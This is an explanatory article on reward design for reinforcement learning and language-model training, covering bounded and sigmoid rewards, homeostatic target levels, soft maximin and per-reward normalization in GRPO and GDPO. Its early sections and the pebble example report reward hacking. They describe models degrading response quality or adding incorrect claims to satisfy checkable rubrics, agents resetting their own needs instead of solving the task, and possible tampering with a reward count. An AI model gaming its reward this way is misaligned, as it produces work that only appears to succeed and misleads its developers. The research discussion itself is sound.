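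*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) tests a bonus that applies only within a limited range. Training Qwen3-1.7B to follow checkable instructions, such as word limits, raised its success rate from 22% to 41% but lowered response quality from 3.98 to 2.16. The researchers then added a bonus for responses whose likelihood under the original model was neither too low nor too high. Quality recovered to 4.01, though the success rate rose only to 29%. Without the lower limit on likelihood, quality fell back to 2.16, and without the upper one it fell to 3.51.

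A bounded reward can still be a bad target. Rubric rewards are bounded because a response can't meet more than all the criteria. But *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that about 90% of the weight in the rubrics it examined was on criteria that rewarded responses for including something. During training, the share of these criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share they met of the criteria about what to avoid fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Responses also became longer and contained more incorrect claims.

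A limit on total reward doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn its task. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, gave agents in a simple maze game a capped bonus for relieving artificial needs. When the agents could also reset those needs directly, only 2 of 80 learned the task, compared with 71 of 80 without that option, even though solving it would have earned more than the capped bonus.

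### What saturation costs

A ceiling can erase real differences between good responses and excellent ones. These differences matter a great deal, according to Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *Chasing the Tail*, which shares two researchers with the log-sigmoid work. They calculate that once the model has moved a moderate distance from its original behaviour, a reward that ranks only the best 10% of responses correctly can do nearly as well as a perfect one. If the reward gets the best responses wrong, performance collapses.

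Their experiments used rubric scores between 0 and 1. Under the first rubrics, the better of two strong responses scored higher only 40% of the time, counting ties as errors, compared with 66% for weaker responses. The researchers then had a language model compare excellent responses and add criteria that distinguished them. Accuracy on strong responses rose to 48%, and the trained model's win rate on health questions rose from 22% to 34%. Over-optimization also began later. In this case, the improvement came from scoring the best responses more accurately, which capping the reward can't do.

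A ceiling on rewards discards useful information only if the high scores are reliable. Fu and colleagues found that the reward model's predicted preferences followed the judged win rate up to about 0.8, but less closely above that. Flattening the reward curve in that region therefore loses little information. A designer could run the same check before choosing a reference, and set a higher reference if the reward model remains accurate at higher scores.

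The sigmoid also gives nearly the same reward to a mediocre response and a disastrous one. A response 4 points below the reference gets 0.02, and one 10 points below gets almost 0. The log-sigmoid keeps them 6 points apart, so it suits cases where some failures are much worse than others, as long as the reward model scores the worse ones much lower.

A floor on reward is most dangerous when extreme values are part of the true objective. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading program, which can make huge gains and losses. Suppose one strategy earns $1 every day, while another earns $2 on 99 days out of 100 and loses $1,000 on the remaining day. The second strategy loses about $8 a day on average. If the designer limits each day's reward to between −5 and 5, the second strategy appears to earn $1.93 a day, and training will favour it over the one that makes money.

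## Agents with several needs: target levels instead of totals

Under a bounded reward, anything beyond the ceiling adds nothing. Living things often face a stricter limit, because too much water, salt or heat can be as dangerous as too little. Biologists call keeping such quantities within narrow bounds homeostasis. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) built homeostasis into reinforcement learning by giving each need a target level and rewarding the agent for moving closer to its targets.

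### Reward as a fall in drive

The theory uses the word "drive" for the total distance between an agent's current levels and its targets:

drive = (sum of |target − level|^n)^(1/m)

reward = drive before the outcome − drive after it

The exponents n and m control how steeply drive rises with distance from the targets and how the needs affect one another. When n is 2 and m is 1, drive is the sum of the squared distances. If an agent has two needs, both with a target of 10, and its levels are 4 and 9, its drive is 36 + 1 = 37.

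| Outcome | New levels | New drive | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit for the first need | 5, 9 | 26 | 11 |
| 1 unit for the second need | 4, 10 | 36 | 1 |
| 6 units for the first need | 10, 9 | 1 | 36 |
| 12 units for the first need | 16, 9 | 37 | 0 |
| 13 units for the first need | 17, 9 | 50 | −13 |

Twelve units are worth nothing because they leave the agent as far above its target as it was below. The relative value of units for the two needs also changes as the agent satisfies them. At the start, a unit for the first need is worth 11 times as much as one for the second. Once the first need has reached its target, another unit for it is worth −1, while a unit for the second is still worth 1.

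Because each reward is a change in drive, the intermediate values cancel over time, as they did in Wang's reward for better predictions. An agent that gave equal weight to all future rewards would therefore care only about where it started and finished. Keramati and Gutkin prove that discounting solves this problem. For any path that ends at the targets, with a discount factor γ below 1:

total discounted reward = starting drive − (1 − γ) × total discounted drive along the way

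Suppose the starting drive is 10 and the discount factor γ is 0.9. An agent that goes straight to its targets earns 10. An agent that first lets its drive rise to 30 and then reaches the targets earns −20 + 0.9 × 30 = 7. Without discounting, both would earn 10, even if a drive of 30 were close to fatal. Instead of relying on the discount factor, a designer could penalize the agent for its current drive at every step.

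### Evidence from animals

Keramati and Gutkin show that the theory reproduces several known patterns of behaviour. Rats work harder for larger portions of food, and harder still when they are hungrier. Animals also tend to avoid risk, which the theory explains by each extra unit being worth less than the last. In the example, the six units that bring the first need up to its target are worth 11, 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1.

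Squared distances can produce these effects, but they cannot explain why one need suppresses another, as when hunger inhibits sexual behaviour or a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus. Suppression requires n > m > 1. With n = 4 and m = 2, supplying the last missing unit of the second need is worth 1 if the first need is at its target, but only 0.014 if the first need is 6 units short.

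The theory also explains why animals act before a need arises. In a 1980 experiment, rats received a distinctive cue each day, followed by an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The drop in temperature gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the researchers gave the cue without the alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal. The rats had learned to warm themselves in advance. A simulated agent learned the same response because warming early kept its temperature closer to the target over the following hours.

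In another experiment, thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water they drank, but not for water delivered straight to the stomach, although both relieved thirst. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain uses taste and smell to estimate how much a food or drink will reduce drive, and bases the reward on that estimate. This would also explain the appeal of saccharin, which tastes like food but provides no energy.

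These successes are weaker evidence than they might appear, since Keramati and Gutkin knew the results when they chose the form of the drive function. New predictions would test the theory better. It predicts that reward should fall, and eventually become negative, as a single portion grows large enough to overshoot the target, and that animals should respond in a brief burst when each portion suddenly shrinks. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* later extended the theory to dopamine responses that vary with an animal's need for salt. But Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that the theory covers only rewards with a matching regulatory system, which leaves out company and novelty.

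To explain overeating, they add a fixed bonus, T, to the reward for very tasty food. If the distance from the target is squared, the bonus has the same effect as raising the target by T ÷ 2K, where K is the amount each portion adds to the level. For example, if each portion adds 1 unit and carries a bonus of 2, an agent with a target of 10 will eat until it reaches 11. With a bonus of 20, it will eat until it reaches 20. A designer who adds an ordinary task reward to a homeostatic one should expect a similar shift, and the formula sets no limit on its size.

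### One learner for each need

Keramati and Gutkin combine all the needs into one reward before the agent learns from it. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) tried keeping the needs separate until the agent had to act. They noted that the brain may not use a common currency and that a designer may not know the relative importance of the needs in advance.

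The agents moved around a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different place. Each resource raised one of four internal levels, all of which fell slightly with every step. An agent that stayed beside one resource would satisfy one need while the other three grew. Each level started at 0.5 and had a target of 5, and the agents had 30,000 steps to learn.

One agent was a single deep Q-network, the kind of program that first learned Atari games. Its reward was the fall in total drive. The other agent had four smaller networks, which together had about as many adjustable weights as the single network. Each of the four received the full input but was rewarded for only one need. The agent added the four networks' estimates for each direction and moved in the direction with the highest total. The table shows an example with two needs and made-up estimates.

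| Move | Food network | Water network | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| East | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| South | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The agent goes east, which neither network ranks first.

Dulberg and colleagues measured the average distance from the targets during the second half of training. The single network needed a long initial period of random moves to do well. The agent with four networks matched or outperformed the best single networks with almost no random exploration. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that each network's choices provide exploration for the others, because a move that satisfies one need takes the agent into situations that are new for the other networks.

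Halfway through some runs, the researchers fixed one need's level at 20, far above its target. The agent with a single network then regulated the other three needs badly and did not clearly recover, while the agent with four networks was hardly affected.

That result may owe more to the reward formula than to the separate networks. The researchers set n at 4 and m at 2, which means that a need far from its target shrinks the reward for improving the others. With one level stuck 15 units from its target, reducing another need's distance from 2 to 1 lowers the total drive by only 0.03, compared with 3 if all the other needs are at their targets. The single network therefore got almost no reward for looking after the remaining needs. Each separate network's drive depended only on its own need, so the same improvement still brought a reward of 3. Training a single network on the sum of the four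 separate rewards would show how much the division into networks contributes, but Dulberg and colleagues don't report that comparison.

The agents also gave very little weight to later rewards. The researchers used a discount factor of 0.5 because it worked best for the single network, and this reduces a reward ten steps away to about a thousandth of its value. Separate networks might work together less well if later rewards counted for more, because each one learns as if it will choose every later move itself.

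The team's longer study, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), compared the two designs in more varied simulated environments. It again found that agents with separate learners explored without prompting and coped better when the environment changed. They also still regulated their needs well as the number of needs grew. The study attributes the last two advantages to the agents' exploration and to more efficient representations, since each learner has less to keep track of.

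### Language models asked to hold a level

Roland Pihlakas and several colleagues have proposed target levels as a basis for safety tests. An agent that understands "enough" should stop when it reaches a target, whereas one that treats every goal as a total to maximize will carry on. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, distinguish goals with a right amount, such as body temperature, from goals where more is always better but each addition matters less, such as money. They wrote text-based tests for both kinds:

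- harvest a resource without preventing it from growing back
- keep one level near its target despite random changes
- keep two independent levels near their targets
- divide a limited harvest between two goods with diminishing returns

Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini took each test ten times, with 100 steps per run. After every step, the program displayed the current levels and the reward, which fell if the model overshot a target.

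Both models usually kept a single level near its target, but often failed with two. In one run, GPT-4o mini had let the second level drift 301 units above its target by step 30. It then consumed more and more of that resource, up to 325 units in a single step, and finished almost 11,000 units above the target. In the test with diminishing returns, Claude 3.5 Haiku at first divided its harvest of 10 units fairly evenly between the two goods. In one run, it put everything into the first good from step 11 onwards and ended with totals of 1,076 and 154. An explicit hint to balance the two goods helped considerably, but some runs still failed.

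The models often did well for a while before going wrong, so they seem to have understood the task. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several causes, including that the models tend to copy their own recent actions. This resembles the repetition bias that Wagner and colleagues propose in people. Researchers could test whether copying contributes to the failures by showing a model its current levels but hiding its earlier choices.

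Pihlakas and Kuriakose set out to illustrate types of failure and published examples instead of overall scores, so their paper doesn't establish how common each type was. Both models they tested were small and are now several generations old. The tests also can't show whether homeostatic rewards improve training, because the models only read about their rewards and weren't trained on the tasks.

### Soft maximin

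Another suggested cause is that developers train language models on plain weighted sums. If a system can exchange one goal for another at a fixed rate, it may lose nothing by pursuing only one of them. A strict alternative is the maximin rule, which judges an option by its lowest score and ignores any improvement that does not raise it.

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, looked for a compromise. Their most successful rule transforms each goal's score, x, and then adds the results:

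transformed score = ln(x + 1) if x is above 0, otherwise 1 − e^(−x)

Gains count for less and less as they grow, while losses count for rapidly more.

| Scores on two goals | Plain sum | Maximin | Soft maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, −3 | 7 | −3 | −16.7 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 20, 1 | 21 | 1 | 3.7 |

The plain sum ranks the first option above the second, despite the loss on one goal. Maximin avoids that choice but gives the second and third options the same score. Soft maximin ranks all three sensibly. It resembles the log-sigmoid transform for reward-model scores, but it penalizes low scores more heavily and has no upper limit. It can also handle target levels if the designer enters each need's distance from its target as a negative score.

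Smith and colleagues compared soft maximin with a threshold rule in four small grid worlds. Agents had to complete a task quickly, and a second reward penalized side effects such as dropped bottles. Under the threshold rule, the agent first keeps side effects within a limit and then maximizes task performance. Soft maximin scored higher during training in three of the four worlds (6.5 to 1.8 in the best case), but both rules reached the same level in those three by the end.

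In the fourth world, the agent had to move a box out of its way without getting the box stuck in a corner. The researchers repeated this test with the side-effect reward multiplied by various constants. The table shows average scores during training.

| Side-effect reward multiplied by | Plain sum | Soft maximin | Threshold rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −15.0 | −15.0 | −15.0 |
| 1 | −15.0 | −10.3 | 10.8 |
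| 10 | −15.0 | 10.9 | 10.7 |
| 100 | 10.9 | 3.8 | 10.5 |

Soft maximin worked well at only one of these four scales. Its curve is almost straight near zero, so a score of −0.1 becomes −0.105 and the rule behaves like a plain sum. A score of −10 becomes about −22,000, which outweighs any realistic gain. Changing a reward's units therefore changes how cautious the agent is, as well as the reward's weight.

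### Whether a single number is enough

Homeostatic reward and soft maximin both end in a single number, and researchers disagree about whether a single number can ever be adequate. In 2021 David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued in *Reward is Enough* that all the abilities we associate with intelligence could arise from maximizing one reward. They wrote that such a reward can represent weighted combinations of goals. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that agents should receive a separate reward for each goal. (Smith also led the work on soft maximin.)

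Part of their case is mathematical. Suppose an agent can provide 10 units of one good and none of the other, or the reverse, or 4 units of each. A weighted sum with weights adding up to 1 always scores the balanced option 4 and at least one of the extremes 5 or more, so no choice of weights will make the agent choose balance. But this is an objection to weighted sums, and other ways of combining the goods into a single number can avoid it. If the target for each good is 10 and drive is the sum of the squared distances from the targets, the balanced option leaves a drive of 72 and each extreme leaves 100. A homeostatic agent, which tries to reduce drive, would therefore choose balance.

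Vamplew and colleagues also point out that no single number can represent a strict order of priority, in which any improvement in safety outweighs every improvement in performance. This is true if both can vary continuously, but if safety takes whole-number values and performance runs from 0 to 99, then 100 × safety + performance gives the right order.

Their biological argument is that the exchange rate between needs changes with an animal's state, since food is worth more to a hungry animal. Changing exchange rates don't rule out a single reward, because Keramati and Gutkin's theory produces them from one drive function. But the agent must know its current levels, because the same meal is rewarding at one level and harmful at another. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) treats homeostasis as the problem of bringing accumulated outcomes close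 to a target, and has the agent track its remaining distance. Its method can then solve such problems when the task has a fixed length, and under narrower conditions when it doesn't.

A stronger argument for separate rewards is that priorities can change. An agent that receives a total of 7 can't tell whether it earned 7 and 0 on its two goals or 3 and 4. If its designers later decide that the second goal matters more, it has to learn again from new experience. An agent that has learned about each goal separately can adjust almost at once, and can report which trade-off led to a bad decision. It still needs a rule for turning several estimates into one action, as do the agents with one network per need.

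Safety is the other main concern. Silver and colleagues imagined an agent that earns a point for every round pebble it collects and develops tools, persuasion and even a company to collect more. Vamplew and colleagues take the same example as a warning, because an agent that never has enough pebbles might use up everything else. The danger comes more from the lack of a limit than from using a single number. A reward that peaked at 100 pebbles would remove the incentive to collect the 101st. But it would not prevent an agent from tampering with the count, as Metoyer's agents did with their artificial needs.

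### A common unit for distance

Target levels solve the problem of excess, but adding up distances still requires a common unit. In the two-need example, suppose the second need is for water and the agent is 1 litre short. If the designer measures water in tenths of a litre, the distance becomes 10 and its square 100. Supplying the missing litre is now worth more than fully meeting the first need, which is worth 36, even though the agent's condition has not changed.

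Separate learners still have this problem if the agent adds up their estimates. If the food network's estimates in the earlier table were ten times as large, the totals would be 50, 44 and 5, and the agent would go north. In 2022, Dulberg and colleagues gave all four needs the same target, starting level and rate of decline, so the units already matched.

One remedy is to divide each distance by the variation the agent can tolerate. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) proposes that artificial agents keep variables such as energy, temperature and mechanical strain within preferred ranges with soft boundaries, instead of at exact targets. The width of each range could be the divisor. This removes the units, but it assumes that reaching the edge of any range is equally bad. The designer has to set the ranges so that this is true.

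Keramati and Gutkin suggest how evolution might have set the scale. They propose that drive measures how unlikely an internal state is for a member of the species, reasoning that animals that strayed into dangerous states left fewer descendants. If a healthy animal's levels follow a bell curve around their targets, this amounts to taking half the squared z-score of each level. If the standard deviations were 0.5 degrees for temperature and 3 units for water, a temperature 1 degree from its target would count as much as a water level 6 units from its target.

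A newly built machine has no such history. Its designer could estimate the usual spread from the machine's recent temperature readings, but frequent overheating would then widen the estimated spread and reduce the penalty for each degree of overheating.

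## How the cases compare, and how normalization can reverse a ranking

The designer of the overheating machine has to decide which temperatures set the scale for one degree, and each of the nine cases involves a similar decision. In the table, "combining" means adding separate rewards or comparing unlike goods, and an absolute value is "recoverable" if the system can still work it out after rescaling.

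| Case | What is rescaled | Comparison set | Before or after combining | Absolute value recoverable | Bounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orbitofrontal neurons | Value of each juice | Recent offers of that juice | Before | Apparently, by a later stage | Yes |
| Parietal neurons | Overall value of each option | Options on offer now | After | Not from one neuron's rate | Yes |
| People learning from pairs of symbols | Each outcome | Outcomes in the same pair | Before | Partly | Relative part only |
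| Internal goals and repetition | Outcome, as best or not (goal account only) | Options available on that trial | Before | Partly (goals), yes (repetition) | Goal reward and repetition bias only |
| Atari agents | Each reward (clipping) or total future reward (PopArt) | Fixed limits or past targets | Only one reward | No (clipping), yes (PopArt) | Yes (clipping), no (PopArt) |
| GRPO and GDPO | The total (GRPO) or each reward (GDPO) | Responses to the same prompt | After (GRPO), before (GDPO) | Not from the advantages | Only by group size |
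| Gated rewards | Secondary reward | Fixed threshold for the primary reward | Before | Not when the gate is closed | If the secondary reward is |
| Sigmoid rewards | Each reward-model score | Responses from the original model | Before | Relative to the reference, except near the limits | Yes |
| Homeostatic agents | Distance of each need from its target | Fixed target | Before | Only if the agent observes its levels | Gains only |

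Under GDPO, changing the group of responses being compared changes how much one reward counts relative to another. Sigmoid and homeostatic rewards are also rescaled before they are combined, but against a fixed reference or target, so the other responses in the group cannot affect a response's rescaled rewards.

### How a third rollout changes the order of two others

Suppose a language model writes two responses to a prompt, and a program scores them on two equally weighted rewards. Response A scores 2 and 0, and response B scores 0 and 1, so A wins on the raw sum. If the program normalizes each reward before adding, as GDPO does, they tie, and they would tie even if A had scored 1,000 on the first reward. In both cases, A is one standard deviation above the mean on the first reward and one below it on the second, and B is the reverse.

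The model now writes a third rollout, which scores either (10, 0) or (0, 10). The table shows the advantages of A and B under each method, leaving out GDPO's batch step. The figures use the population standard deviation, which divides by the number of rollouts. Using the sample standard deviation would shrink every figure but wouldn't change the rankings.

| Third rollout | A, total normalized | B, total normalized | A, each reward normalized | B, each reward normalized |
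|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| (10, 0) | −0.58 | −0.83 | −1.17 | 0.49 |
| (0, 10) | −0.58 | −0.83 | 0.60 | −1.30 |

The third rollout has a total of 10 in both cases, so normalizing the total gives A and B the same advantages either way, with A ahead. Normalizing each reward puts B ahead by 1.66 in one group and A ahead by 1.90 in the other. The means cancel when we compare A with B, which leaves only the two divisors:

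A's lead = 2 ÷ spread of first reward − 1 ÷ spread of second reward

With (10, 0) in the group, the spreads of the two rewards are 4.32 and 0.47, so a point of the second reward counts about nine times as much as a point of the first. With (0, 10) instead, the spreads are 0.94 and 4.50, and a point of the first reward counts almost five times as much as a point of the second. In the (10, 0) group, B would be just as far ahead if it had earned only 0.01 points of the second reward, because it is the only rollout to earn any, and its z-score is therefore 1.41 whatever the amount. GDPO's batch step cannot restore the original order because it adjusts every rollout in the same way.

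Normalizing only the total can never reverse an order within a group:

A's lead = (A's total − B's total) ÷ spread of the totals

Because the spread is positive, dividing by it always gives the rollout with the higher total the higher advantage, for any number of rewards and any weights. The division changes only the size of the gap between the first two rollouts' advantages, which falls from 2.00 to 0.25 when the third rollout is added to the group.

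This guarantee is useful only if the raw sum ranks the rollouts well, and that ranking depends on the units of each reward. If the designer had measured the first reward in units four times as large, A would have scored 0.5 and lost to B. Ichihara and colleagues write that their method, which normalizes each reward separately, preserves "the order of preferences". They mean that the order within a group stays the same if someone changes the units or zero point of any reward, and they prove that GRPO, which adds the rewards first, lacks this property. However, normalizing first makes the order depend on the other rollouts in the group.

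In training, the third rollout is whatever else the model happens to write. For the same prompt and model, the update makes B more probable and A less probable if that rollout scores (10, 0), and does the opposite if it scores (0, 10). Ichihara and colleagues note that in a finite group, the correlation between a reward and the advantage is random and varies less as the group grows. If the group contained 64 copies each of A and B, one rollout of (10, 0) would put B ahead by 0.43 instead of 1.66. Even with unlimited rollouts, the exchange rate would still shift as training changed what the model writes.

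### Equal totals with unequal advantages

In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) trained models at Apple to describe images, using one reward for the share of a caption's claims that were correct and useful, another for covering the contents of a reference caption, and a third for clear and fluent language. They prove that under GRPO, if the other rollouts stay the same, a rollout's advantage depends only on its weighted total, because the rollout affects the mean and spread of the group's totals only through its own total. When each reward is normalized with its own mean and spread, shifting a point from one reward to another usually changes the advantage even if the total stays the same.

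For example, suppose a group has three rollouts with rewards (2, 0), (0, 2) and (10, 0). The first two have equal totals, so GRPO gives them equal advantages. Normalizing each reward separately puts (0, 2) ahead of (2, 0) by 1.66.

Ye and colleagues regard this as an advantage of separate normalization. They argue that GRPO discards real differences between captions with different strengths, and that keeping them gives the model a more informative signal. They tested both methods on a model with 3 billion parameters, using eight rollouts per image. On a benchmark of correctness and completeness, the model scored 43.3 before training, 38.0 after training with GRPO and 52.0 with separate normalization. On a test of whether captions help to answer questions about an image, the corresponding scores were 70.0, 67.0 and 75.0. The GRPO model's captions were also about a quarter shorter than the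 original model's.

These differences are large, but they don't show that distinguishing between equal totals caused them. Normalizing first also changes how much each reward influences training, and the comparison gave the three rewards equal weights under both methods. GRPO might have done better with weights suited to its raw scores. The proof also doesn't show that the better caption will get the higher advantage. Any difference between the advantages of equal totals is an error if a designer has set the weights so that equal totals are equally good, but if the weights are a guess, there is no special reason to treat those totals as equal either.

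Separate normalization has a clearer benefit when one reward tends to fall as another rises. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) points out that such rewards can nearly cancel, so their totals barely vary and noise is magnified. For example, three rollouts scoring (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.51) have totals of 1, 1 and 1.01. GRPO gives the third rollout an advantage of 1.41, although its total is only 0.01 higher, while separate normalization gives it 0.02 before the batch step.

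### Adding up people's utilities

Economists and philosophers face the same problem when they add up different people's preferences. A person's choices between gambles can show that they prefer coffee to tea twice as strongly as they prefer tea to water. Economists record such preferences as utilities, but these numbers have no natural unit or zero, so economists can't tell from them whether Alice prefers coffee to tea more strongly than Bob prefers beer to vodka.

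Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, derive one solution from a set of axioms, which is to rescale each person's utilities so that the worst alternative gets 0 and the best gets 1, then rank the alternatives by the sum. This is range normalization followed by addition, and it has the same side effect. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017) gives an example with two people and three alternatives. One person's utilities are 1, 0 and 0, and the other's are 1/3, 1 and 0, so the first alternative beats the second by 1.33 to 1. If the first person's utility for the second alternative were 1/2 instead of 0, the second would win by 1.5 to 1.33, even though both people would still rank those two alternatives as before. Only the comparison with the third alternative would have changed.

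Dhillon and Mertens quote an argument that this dependence is unavoidable, because we can learn how strongly someone prefers one thing to another only by seeing how they compare both with other things. The blog post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* states more generally that any normalization must violate independence of irrelevant alternatives if it respects unanimous preferences and doesn't let one person decide everything.

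Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, divide this independence into two conditions. First, the ranking of the available alternatives should ignore people's preferences about unavailable ones. Second, removing an available alternative should not change the ranking of the rest. They show that no rule can meet both conditions and also be rational, respect unanimous preferences and treat everyone alike. Normalizing over the available alternatives satisfies the first condition, and normalizing over every possible alternative satisfies the second. GDPO normalizes over the available rollouts, so adding one can reverse the order of two others.

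Range normalization can also hide how much is at stake when the comparison set is narrow. Peitler and Schlag borrow an example in which four children get 1,001 toys each and a fifth dies, or the four get 1,000 each and the fifth lives. If these are the only alternatives, range normalization makes one toy worth as much to each of the four as life is to the fifth, so the extra toys win by 4 to 1. If the set also includes alternatives in which the other children die, one toy becomes a tiny part of each child's range, and saving the fifth child wins.

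Peitler and Schlag also show how normalization can change a judgment about prices. In their example, a seller charges students $20 and adults $35, but would charge everyone $30 if the law required a single price. Economists measure the benefit to buyers by how much more than the price those buyers would have been willing to pay. By this measure, a single price raises the total benefit from $71,250 to $82,500. Peitler and Schlag instead divide each group's benefit by what it would gain if the good were free.

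| Pricing | Students | Adults | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prices | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Single price | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.39 |

If there are as many students as adults, separate prices now look better. Each dollar of benefit to students counts about six times as much as a dollar to adults, because students had less to gain from a free good. Peitler and Schlag see this as a way to account for adults not compensating students for a higher price. But someone who thinks a dollar should count equally for everyone would see the new ranking as a mistake.

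### Equal say for moral theories

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord study a similar problem in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. Someone unsure which moral theory is true might score each option by every theory and average the scores, weighting each theory by how likely it seems. But the theories, like rewards, have no common unit. The three philosophers argue that equally credible theories should have "equal say", and suggest more speculatively that their approach could combine incommensurable goods, such as human wellbeing and the environment.

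They reject range normalization because it gives too much influence to theories that divide almost all options into two classes. They imagine that Sophie is 99% confident in a utilitarian theory and 1% confident in one that forbids all lying. The utilitarian scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, so saving her family covers a tiny part of it. On the other theory's scale, a lie covers the whole distance from best to worst. Under range normalization, Sophie would have to tell the truth to a murderer looking for her family. A yes-or-no reward would have the same advantage over a reward with rare extreme scores.

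They prefer to give every theory's scores the same variance, which amounts to comparing z-scores. Their geometric argument for this treats a theory's scores for *n* options as a point in *n*-dimensional space. A theory that scores every option the same has no influence on the decision, so they measure a theory's influence by its distance from the nearest theory of that kind. With ordinary straight-line distance, this is proportional to the standard deviation of the scores. Other measures of distance would favour normalizing by the range or by the average distance from the median, but a second argument, based on voting power, also supports equal variance.

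This is a better argument for GDPO's z-scores than any that depends on the brain, but the philosophers apply it differently. They prefer to equalize variance across all the decisions someone might face, whereas GDPO does so separately for each prompt. One of their reasons is that normalizing within each decision can produce a cycle. Their example works equally well with three responses and three rewards:

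| Response | Reward 1 (weight 0.4) | Reward 2 (weight 0.3) | Reward 3 (weight 0.3) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Y | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Z | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |

Z has the highest raw total, followed by Y and then X. If the responses appear in pairs, normalization makes every difference the same size, so the response favored by the signals with more total weight wins. Y beats X with 0.7 of the weight, and Z beats Y with 0.7, but X beats Z with 0.6.

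Their other reason is that some decisions matter more under one theory than under another. Whether to tell a lie may matter little to a utilitarian but a great deal to a Kantian. Similarly, responses to a question about medication may differ greatly in safety, while responses to a request for a poem hardly differ. Normalizing within each prompt gives both sets of safety scores the same spread.

If a designer used the same divisors for every prompt, A and B would keep the same order whatever the third rollout was. But those divisors are hard to estimate. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord admit that people will often have little idea where an option lies among all possible options. A training program can collect thousands of scores, but they come from a model that keeps changing.

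Equal variance within each group doesn't give rewards equal influence over a whole training run either, because some rewards vary in far more groups than others. Zheng and colleagues set out to correct this imbalance.

The idea of equal say is open to dispute. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord discuss the objection that theories, unlike people, cannot be treated unfairly. The objection applies even more clearly to rewards, since nothing is wrong with a format reward having less influence than a correctness reward. Equal variance is a reasonable default when a designer has no idea how two rewards compare, but a designer who knows should use that knowledge.

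### Which of the brain's reasons apply to machines

Computers aren't constrained by a narrow range of values the way neurons are by their limited range of firing rates. The common 32-bit format stores numbers up to about 3 × 10³⁸, with roughly seven significant digits whether they are large or small, so shrinking a reward frees no capacity. A problem arises only when numbers of very different sizes are added. In this format, 100,000 plus 0.001 is exactly 100,000, so the smaller reward is lost. A more precise format prevents this without normalization.

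Noise is a stronger reason for the brain to normalize, but it doesn't apply directly to AI rewards. A neuron adds its own noise to the rescaled signal, whereas dividing a reward by its spread also shrinks the errors already in that reward. If two responses differ by 1 point and the typical error is 0.5, dividing by 10 leaves a difference of 0.1 and an error of 0.05, so the difference is no easier to detect.

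The monkeys' decision circuit seems to restore the exchange rate after the values have been rescaled. Noise enters between these two steps, so the rescaling makes choices more precise. GDPO would gain nothing by restoring the exchange rate, because no noise enters between dividing the rewards and adding them. Multiplying each reward by its old spread would simply undo the division. The efficiency argument for range adaptation therefore doesn't support normalizing rewards separately.

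Separate normalization can still reduce noise when one reward is much less reliable than the others. Ichihara and colleagues tested this with a simulated learner that chose among 50 actions and sampled eight at a time. Its three rewards mostly measured the same underlying quality, which had a standard deviation of 1, but their noise had standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO improved the less noisy rewards slowly or not at all, while separate normalization improved all three.

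In large groups, the ratio of real differences between the actions to noise would be about 0.3 in the raw sum and about 2.3 after separate normalization. But using only the most reliable reward would have given a ratio of 10. Dividing by the spread helped because most of the spread in the first reward was noise. It would do harm if the large spread came from real differences, such as a response that deserved its score of 10.

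The parallel is even weaker for energy. Neurons use energy for every spike, whereas a processor uses about as much to add two large numbers as two small ones. Most of the compute in this kind of training goes to generating rollouts. More rollouts make an update more reliable, as more neurons make a signal more reliable, but normalization calls for caution when there are few rollouts. If scores follow a bell curve, a standard deviation estimated from four rollouts is typically off by about 40%, and from 16 by about 18%. The orbitofrontal neurons needed at least 10 to 20 trials to adapt fully. GDPO estimates new spreads for every prompt, and Liu and colleagues used only four rollouts per prompt in their tool-calling experiments.

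The closest parallel to a neuron's limited range of values is the learning rate, which works well only for updates within a certain range of sizes. Rescaling helps in both cases. Some common training algorithms, such as Adam, already adjust each step to the size of recent updates. This compensates for a constant change in the scale of all rewards, but not for one reward being much larger than another or for sudden jumps.

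Those jumps do more harm in a shared network, because a large update for one task can disturb what the network has learned about others. PopArt limits this disturbance without changing which outcomes are better. When a language model learns from a total reward, dividing that total by a single number can also keep the updates manageable without changing how the responses rank. The learning rate is therefore a good reason to rescale the total, but not to give each reward its own divisor.
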